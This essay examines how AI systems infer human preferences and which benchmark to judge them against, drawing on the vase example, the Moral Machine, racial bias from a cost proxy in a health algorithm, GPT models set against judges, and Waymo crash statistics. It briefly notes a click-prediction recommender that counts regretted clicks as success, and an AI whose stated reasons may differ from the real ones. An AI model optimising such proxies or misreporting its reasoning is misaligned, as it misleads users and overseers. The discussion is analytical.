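People rarely mention preferences they take for granted. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes that a robot can infer some of these preferences from its surroundings, because people have already arranged those surroundings to suit themselves. In the paper's main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, so the robot can infer that she probably wants it left intact.

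Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have a 20% chance of breaking it on each crossing, and its chance of surviving all ten would be 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%. If she did care, the risk would be 1% per crossing, and the vase's chance of surviving would be 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%. The intact vase is therefore about eight times as likely if she cares. The carpet is much less informative, because it would look the same either way.

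The algorithm applies this reasoning to every feature of the room at once. For each possible set of goals, it uses the noisy-choice rule to calculate how likely each possible past was, then adds up the probabilities of the pasts that end in the present state. It then picks the goals that make the present state most likely, taking into account how plausible each set of goals was to begin with.

In small simulated worlds, Shah and colleagues' robot walked around the vase. It also picked apples without instructions after seeing two in a basket. In another test, it let a toy train run along a track, while a second robot, designed to avoid changing anything, immediately broke the train to keep it where it was.

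When the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot broke it, because an intact vase was then no evidence of what she wanted. Oddly, the robot did better when it wasn't told where Alice had started. It then considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it left the vase alone.

The robot also knew exactly how its world worked and which features might matter, which it wouldn't know in a real house. Shah and colleagues add that the inferred goals usually favor leaving things as they are, which can conflict with an instruction to change something. The method also misses preferences that nobody had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the air.

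Alice could have moved the vase, but many people can't change their surroundings so easily. A cold apartment may mean that the tenant likes the cold or that they can't afford heating. A street light may stay broken for years because nobody got around to reporting it. A polluted river reflects what the factory's owners wanted much more than what the people downstream wanted.

One of the tests shows how such mistakes can arise. When the algorithm wrongly assumed that Alice had been at work for far longer than she had, it inferred from her harvest of only two apples that she didn't care much about them. Overestimating a tenant's income would lead to the same kind of error, which a programmer could correct by supplying the tenant's real budget. The river case is harder to correct because the algorithm assumes that one person shaped the world. A fix would have to account for several people with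 different goals and very different power.

### Clicks that people regret

Even people who are free to choose don't always choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absentmindedly eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Online platforms risk the same mistake when they treat time spent as a sign of enjoyment.

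In their model, each user has a thoughtful self and an impulsive self. The thoughtful self decides whether to visit the platform, and after each video it wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may still keep the user watching, with probability *p* after each video. If a wanted video is worth *v* and the time it takes is worth *W*, the averages per visit are

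videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, a platform could see the following:

| Videos | q | p | Videos watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only viewing time can hardly tell the second row from the third. In the last row, a visit would leave the user slightly worse off, so the user quits. The platform would see viewing time rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

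The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so greed doesn't cause the problem. An AI recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has the same problem, because a correctly predicted click counts as a success even if the user regrets it.

Tempting videos may also be more enjoyable, so they aren't always bad for users. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine behavioral data with even small amounts of other data to find out whether their tempting videos are also more enjoyable.

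They treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and viewing data can't confirm it. The assumption is sensible for potato chips, but someone may regret an evening of comedy only because they think they should always be working.

### Forty million verdicts on a runaway car

Asking people what they think is right avoids some of this guesswork. The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be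 spared than old ones, averaged over the other factors.

Visitors also tended to spare executives over homeless people, and the preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences.

Some of the same researchers wanted to use the answers to make decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people. They estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as the number of people at risk and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then averaged these weights into a single model that a car could consult in a split second if it had no safe option and the law didn't settle the matter.

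The averaged model is a shortcut for holding a vote among the individual models. On 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, it made the same choice as a simulated vote 98.2% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the individual models, each based on only about 14 answers, were accurate, or that the choices were right.

Averaging can also overturn a majority. If 60 voters give a feature a weight of +1 and 40 give it −2, the average is −0.2, so the model scores options with that feature lower even though most voters favor it.

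### What a majority can settle

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to treating such data as a benchmark for ethical behavior. The data describe what people prefer, so a car that matched the majority perfectly would be wrong whenever the majority was wrong. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the philosopher John Harris accuses the experiment of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality and the law. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that following majority intuitions may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, despite the strong public preference for sparing the young.

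The answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) found that people's preferred action depended strongly on whether they took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

Voting on principles instead of individual crashes doesn't remove this problem. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) used the Moral Machine answers to simulate a parliament divided among six ethical principles, and found that the results depended heavily on how the principles were formulated. One principle was to save as many years of life as possible, with children counted as 10 years old, seniors as 60 and everyone living to 85. One child then counts for 75 years and two seniors for 50, so the car should save the child,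 whereas a principle of saving the most lives would favor the seniors.

*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) argues that the whole setup is wrong because it turns a judgment about what one driver should do into a rule for every car. A single driver's choice affects one crash, but a rule that always protected passengers would make every street more dangerous for pedestrians.

Supporters of voting can reply that somebody has to choose the rule. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing. If there are no agreed principles to program, it is hard to see why a carmaker's engineers should have more say than the people who share the road with its cars. Awad and colleagues add that even a rule all ethicists accepted would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars.

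This is a good argument for consulting the public, but it concerns who has the authority to decide, not whether the decision is right. A voter on the losing side can think a rule is legitimate but wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite a suggestion that combining many people's views could produce better moral judgments than any individual's because personal mistakes cancel out, but mistakes that people share would remain, as with Goldberg's psychologists.

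The Moral Machine was also a poor substitute for a public vote because its visitors were self-selected. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports the objection that they were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave first reactions instead of reasoned views. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample may not be representative and that public preferences shouldn't necessarily decide policy. They hope governments will hold inclusive public consultations.

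The democratic case is stronger when voters know the subject and are affected by the result. Noothigattu and some colleagues helped apply the method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models built from their answers predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

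*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a method for decisions such as who gets a donated kidney. The method accounts for ignorance, confusion and bias in people's moral judgments, so it could meet some of the objections to counting raw opinions. But someone has to decide which judgments are biased, and if most people share the bias, another vote won't reveal it.

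## Whether present practice is the right standard

When people can't agree on what is right, evaluators often use present practice as the standard. An AI system that matches it counts as acceptable, and one that beats it counts as an improvement. This is a sensible place to start, because present practice will continue if nobody adopts the system. But present practice may have faults that a system inherits, and people sometimes disagree about whether a departure from it is a fault.

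### Past spending as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

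The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but insurance data doesn't record need. The algorithm's developers used medical spending as a proxy, training it to predict each patient's costs for the coming year. Sicker people generally cost more, but spending reflects the care people received, and Black patients received less. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transportation, discrimination and justified distrust of the health system.

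The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it was nearly unbiased at predicting cost, the task its developers gave it. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

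The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no algorithm can know in advance, so the researchers also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows the 3% of patients that each algorithm rated highest.

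| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

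The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements showed the same gap, so the choice of illness measure doesn't explain it.

Comparing the algorithm with doctors would not have exposed its bias against Black patients. Doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a little of the bias, so an algorithm that matched their choices would have kept most of it.

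### A war crimes appeal

Few people would defend giving less help to sicker patients, but it is harder to say who is wrong when an AI system follows the law more closely than judges do.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. A military chief had supported another army that attacked civilians, and a lower court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The defense argued that the prosecution had to prove he had directed his support specifically toward those crimes.

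The researchers gave some judges an earlier decision that supported the conviction and gave others one that supported reversing it. They also varied the defendant, who either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The earlier decision was legally relevant but not binding. The defendant's later behavior was supposed to be irrelevant, although a judge could argue that remorse is some evidence of his earlier intentions.

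Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the judges with 91 law students who got the same case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times in each version, in work they first released as a 2025 working paper. These are the shares that upheld the conviction:

| Earlier decision supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
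|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

The earlier decision influenced GPT-4o and the students, while the defendant's character made little difference to them. The judges, by contrast, upheld 93% of convictions when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% when he was sympathetic, and the earlier decision had no detectable effect on their rulings in the expected direction.

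Nearly all the judges' sympathy appears in the first row, and each figure for the judges is based on ten people or fewer. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse although their written reasons pointed toward upholding the conviction, perhaps because they had only an hour. The evidence about GPT-4o is also limited. Its 100 answers reflect how much one model varies, not what 100 independent judges would think. The case file was too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier decision. It upheld 76% of convictions even when the earlier decision supported reversal, which suggests that it generally favors the lower court.

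Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good deeds and then dismissed them. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction in every version. One likely reason is that models learn from judicial opinions, in which judges present themselves as following the law. None of the judges in the experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a model trained on those reasons could fail to learn that sympathy affected their decisions.

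Lawyers call strict adherence to legal rules *formalism*. *Legal realists* reply that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own values, and many realists think they should. The Washington Post column in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* sets out both readings of the experiment, as evidence of judges' fallibility or of "their superior wisdom." Posner made the realist case in a 2026 lecture by pointing out that law students decide the way the model does, and asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the lecture.)

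That comparison doesn't show that the judges were right. Experience might teach judges when a rule produces injustice, or it might make them confident enough to indulge their sympathies. In this case sympathy seems at least as good an explanation. Remorse is a reason for a lighter sentence, but it is hard to see how joining a reconciliation commission after a war could change whether someone aided crimes during it.

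### A capped payout

The judges' departures look better in a more ordinary case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A woman had been severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap.

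The researchers told some judges that they sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. They told the others that they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that state to be the one where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic.

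In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-5 and scored its responses against the answers they considered legally correct. GPT-5 was right in all 200 attempts, while the judges were right 52% of the time. If the judges' decisions were used as the answer key, a model that followed the law perfectly would therefore be expected to score about 52%.

Some judges made mistakes, such as misidentifying the state where the injured woman lived. Others seem to have been avoiding the cap in Kansas law. Kansas law was correct for 46% of the judges, but only 31% applied it. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, when the accident happened in Kansas, every judge applied the cap if the driver was the more sympathetic party, but only a third did if the injured woman was. That difference may be due to chance, because each version had only about eight judges and sympathy had no significant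 effect overall.

Judges who disliked the cap were not alone. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment. But the Kansas court ruled that the cap violated the right to a jury trial, not that a judge who dislikes one state's law can choose another's. A woman whose compensation depends on which judge she gets also has a reason to prefer the formalist.

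Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer. The standard lists several connections for the judge to weigh, including where the injury happened, so two careful judges could reach different results. If so, some of the judges' supposed errors were legitimate differences of judgment, and GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects agreement with the researchers' interpretation. This doesn't excuse the judges' departures from Wyoming's rule, which gave them no such discretion.

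Formalism also varies between AI models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but the older GPT-4.1 followed the law only half the time. It always got the South Dakota cases right and the Wyoming cases wrong, apparently because it applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the rule.

These were single written cases without clerks, colleagues or time to reflect, so real courts may do better than 52%. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review a different use of AI in court, predicting reoffending and missed court dates. They find that comparisons with judges are difficult and give mixed results. Experiments can give people and algorithms the same task, but only by leaving out much of what a judge would normally know.

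### Safer than which driver?

Driving should be an easier place to compare AI with present practice, because nobody disputes that car crashes are bad. Waymo's robotaxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

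A robotaxi company knows its own crashes and mileage almost exactly, but researchers have to estimate the human crash rate. They usually start with the number of crashes that police recorded in the same areas and divide it by the miles people drove there, which government agencies estimate from traffic counts. To make the comparison fair, they leave out vehicles such as heavy trucks, match the types of road, and give more weight to the neighborhoods where the robotaxis drive most. They may also adjust for crashes that nobody reported to the police. US regulators have estimated that about a third of injury crashes go unreported.

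These choices affect the result. Suppose police records show 2.7 cars in injury crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has 0.72, which is 73% fewer. If police miss 32% of injury crashes, the true human rate is 2.7 / 0.68 ≈ 4.0, and the fleet has 82% fewer. The correction is reasonable if the company reports minor injuries that human drivers would often keep from the police, but it adds nine percentage points to the reported reduction. Both rates count a car as involved even if someone else caused the crash.

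The human average also includes people who shouldn't be driving. Suppose drunk drivers account for 2% of miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. With an average of 4.0, the rate for everyone else is

4.0 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 10) ≈ 3.4

Drunk driving can't explain why the robotaxis have so many fewer injury crashes than the average driver, because they still have 79% fewer than sober drivers. If the most careful drivers crash half as often as the average, the robotaxis have 64% fewer injury crashes than those drivers. Only drivers who crash less than a fifth as often as the average would crash less often than the robotaxis.

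A mismatch in road types can distort the comparison in either direction. Freeways usually have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets, so a national average that includes freeways is too strict a benchmark for a fleet that stays in the city. If the fleet later moves onto freeways, a benchmark based on city streets becomes too lenient.

The injury figure is much weaker evidence about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, or about three deaths in 270 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet as safe as human drivers could have one death or five by chance.

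Crash rates also miss new kinds of failure. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't affect its injury record. But they could have killed road workers, and a human driver who tried to get around a police roadblock would be in serious trouble, whatever their crash record.

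### A careful and competent driver

British law judges drivers against the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, not the average one. A person who falls below that standard commits careless driving, even if most other people on the road are doing the same thing. Similarly, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles for self-driving cars to aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent" human drivers.

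The standard is a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and who is therefore safer than the average driver. It also applies to conduct in a particular situation, so a robotaxi with an excellent crash rate can still fall below it by driving into a road closure. A careful driver still meets the standard after a crash if a child ran out too late for anyone to stop.

Engineers model how a careful and competent driver would react, because police records don't identify such drivers and nobody can look up their crash rate. A United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems describes a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognize a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A car at 60 km/h travels about 19 meters in those 1.15 seconds. If another car cuts in so close that the model driver would hit it too, regulators can treat the collision as unpreventable.

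Waymo's researchers built a similar model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022, they reported simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, in which the model driver or Waymo's software replaced the person who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. These results come from a small number of crashes run in the company's own simulator, and they aren't directly comparable with the 82% figure from real roads. But this comparison is closer to the standard in British law, and the software's lead over an attentive driver was modest.

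### Reasons to trust present practice

Present practice often contains knowledge that nobody has written down. Radiologists compare a scan with a patient's earlier images, and a judge may notice something in court that isn't in the file. Complaints, accidents and lawsuits have also probably removed some of the worst faults from a practice that has lasted for decades.

However, this kind of testing finds only the faults that someone notices and has the power to complain about. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, but the pattern persisted. Doctors who stop treatment for patients they expect to die don't find out which ones would have recovered.

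A second argument is that people can contest human decisions. A losing party can appeal, voters can remove an elected official, and a patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision. In the 2026 lecture, Posner said that when a case is too close to call, a person should "flip the coin so we can argue about it." Posner also warned that the reasons an AI system gives may not be the ones that produced its decision.

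That objection applies to people too. The judges who favored the remorseful defendant wrote opinions about precedent and the statute, and an appeal could have challenged only those opinions. Still, a court system includes appeals, public hearings and rules for removing judges, and a company that sells an AI judge would have to provide a substitute for each of these safeguards.

The third argument is that people's mistakes are familiar and tend to be independent. Suppose loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A creditworthy person who applies to all three banks has a 0.1³ = 0.1% chance of being refused by all of them. If the banks instead use the same AI system, which wrongly refuses only 5%, the applicant gets the same answer everywhere, so the chance is 5%. Each bank wrongly refuses fewer people, but 50 times as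 many creditworthy applicants are refused by all three.

The argument is weaker when people's mistakes aren't independent. In the 1930s, one lender after another could refuse an applicant from a neighborhood that federal maps had marked as high-risk. Human judgment protects people in this way only if the decision-makers don't all share the same prejudice or follow the same bad rule.

### The reversal test

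People may also prefer present practice just because it is present practice. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* to check for this in debates about enhancing human intelligence. The test applies to someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad. If they think decreasing it would be bad too, they believe that the quantity is already at or near its best level and should be able to explain why. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view.

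For example, suppose real judges follow the law in 52% of cases, as in the car accident experiment, and a court considers software that would raise this to 64% by pointing out possible errors. An opponent says this would make the court too rigid. Under the reversal test, we ask whether the opponent would welcome a change that lowered the figure to 40%. The opponent presumably would not, and then has to explain why 52% is about right. This is difficult because nobody chose that level, and it results partly from judges misreading where someone lived.

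The opponent could reply that changing a court's procedures is expensive and risky. Bostrom and Ord accept answers of that kind, but they have a second test to separate the cost of changing from the value of the result. Suppose worse legal training is about to lower the figure from 52% to 40%, and the court installs the software to keep it at 52%. Years later the training improves again, and the figure will rise to 64% unless the court removes the software. Removing it is now the disruptive choice. An opponent who would keep the software can't also say that 64% is too rigid, so the original objection can only be about the cost or risk of changing.

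The test is weakened by treating the issue as a single quantity. A court that comes to follow the law in 64% of cases is better than before if its judges stopped misreading facts, but it may be worse if they stopped making justified exceptions. The opponent may therefore care only about which cases make up the percentage and have no view about the best percentage. That is a good answer, but it supports better software rather than no software. The court could use a tool that checks facts and leaves the exceptions to the judge.

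Another criticism is that the test demands an explanation that a practice's defenders may be unable to give even though they are right, because the practice may contain knowledge that nobody has written down. But they don't need to explain fully why it works if they have evidence that it has adapted to its purpose, such as a record of courts trying stricter and looser approaches and returning to the present one. Without such evidence, an appeal to hidden wisdom could defend every existing practice, including ones that contradict each other.

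The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that some preference for the status quo is rational. He drew on G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, not just to maximize value. Most people wouldn't exchange a friend for a slightly better one. Someone could value being judged by another person in the same way, and accept a few more errors to keep it. Cohen's view is a much weaker reason to keep an injury rate or a misread address, since neither is valuable in itself.

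### Real people in tests, ideal people in debates

Comparisons with present practice are fair only if everyone means the same thing by "present practice". In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) points out that researchers test AI against actual people, but people debating whether to use AI often compare it with an ideal person.

Collins's example is a 2023 study that compared physicians' replies to 195 medical questions on a public Reddit forum with replies from an early version of ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians', and called 45% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'. One physician told someone worried about cancer, "I would advise stop googling." Collins read the replies and found that the physicians' averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211.

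The study was an easy test for ChatGPT, because a short forum reply doesn't show how a doctor treats a patient in an office. An advertiser who says AI is more caring than doctors is relying on a weak human baseline. But a critic who replies that AI can't match a wise physician with plenty of time is describing a doctor many patients never see. The study's comparison is the relevant one for someone whose alternative is a short forum reply, but not for someone who can see a good doctor tomorrow.

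Both sides of the debate about judges can also be selective. Legal realists defend the judge who bends a rule to prevent an injustice, but the judges in the experiments also misread facts and voted against their own reasoning. Supporters of AI may compare these judges, who worked alone under time pressure, with a model that has a complete and accurate file, although real files are often incomplete and inaccurate.

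An ideal can still be a proper standard. British law, for example, holds both people and machines to the ideal of the careful and competent driver. The double standard arises when someone holds AI to the ideal and excuses people from it without giving a reason.

### When AI should have to do better

Sometimes there is a reason to hold an AI system to a higher standard than present practice. Scale, the reason people mention most often, isn't enough by itself. A system that decides 40,000 loan applications a day and gets 4% wrong makes 1,600 mistakes, but loan officers who get 5% wrong would make 2,000 on the same applications.

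Scale matters when the same mistake keeps happening to the same people, as with the applicant whom three banks refuse, and when many mistakes happen at once. A faulty software update could make a whole fleet of self-driving cars mishandle road closures on the same morning, whereas human drivers wouldn't all make that mistake together. Years of good results are weak evidence that the next update will be safe, so a regulator can reasonably require tests of each major change and a way to stop the fleet quickly.

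A repeated weakness is also worth exploiting. A fraudster who learns what fools a widely used system can use the trick everywhere the system is used until somebody fixes it, instead of having to start again with each loan officer.

A stricter standard can also protect people who would be worse off despite an overall improvement. Suppose a city's human drivers injure 900 car occupants and 100 cyclists a year, and replacing them with robotaxis would change those numbers to 300 and 200. Total injuries would fall by half, but injuries to cyclists would double. The city could require robotaxis to be at least as safe as human drivers for each group, not just on average. It might set a higher standard for cyclists, who didn't choose to ride in a robotaxi.

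It is fair to expect more of an AI system than of people when the system is easy to improve. The makers of the health algorithm removed most of the measured bias by changing its target, and a correction like that can reach every hospital that uses the software, whereas nobody can correct thousands of judges or doctors so easily. If a company knows about a fault and can fix it for everyone, it is a poor excuse to say that people have the same fault.

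But waiting for a better system can also cause harm. Suppose human drivers cause 10,000 injury crashes a year in a city, and robotaxis that could take over a tenth of the driving would crash half as often. Each year of delay then leads to about 500 extra injury crashes. A regulator who delays the robotaxis until they are 80% safer than human drivers needs a reason to think the delay will prevent more harm than that, such as evidence that a fleet-wide failure is likely. Limiting the number of robotaxis at first, and allowing more as the evidence improves, would often reduce that risk while keeping some of the benefit.
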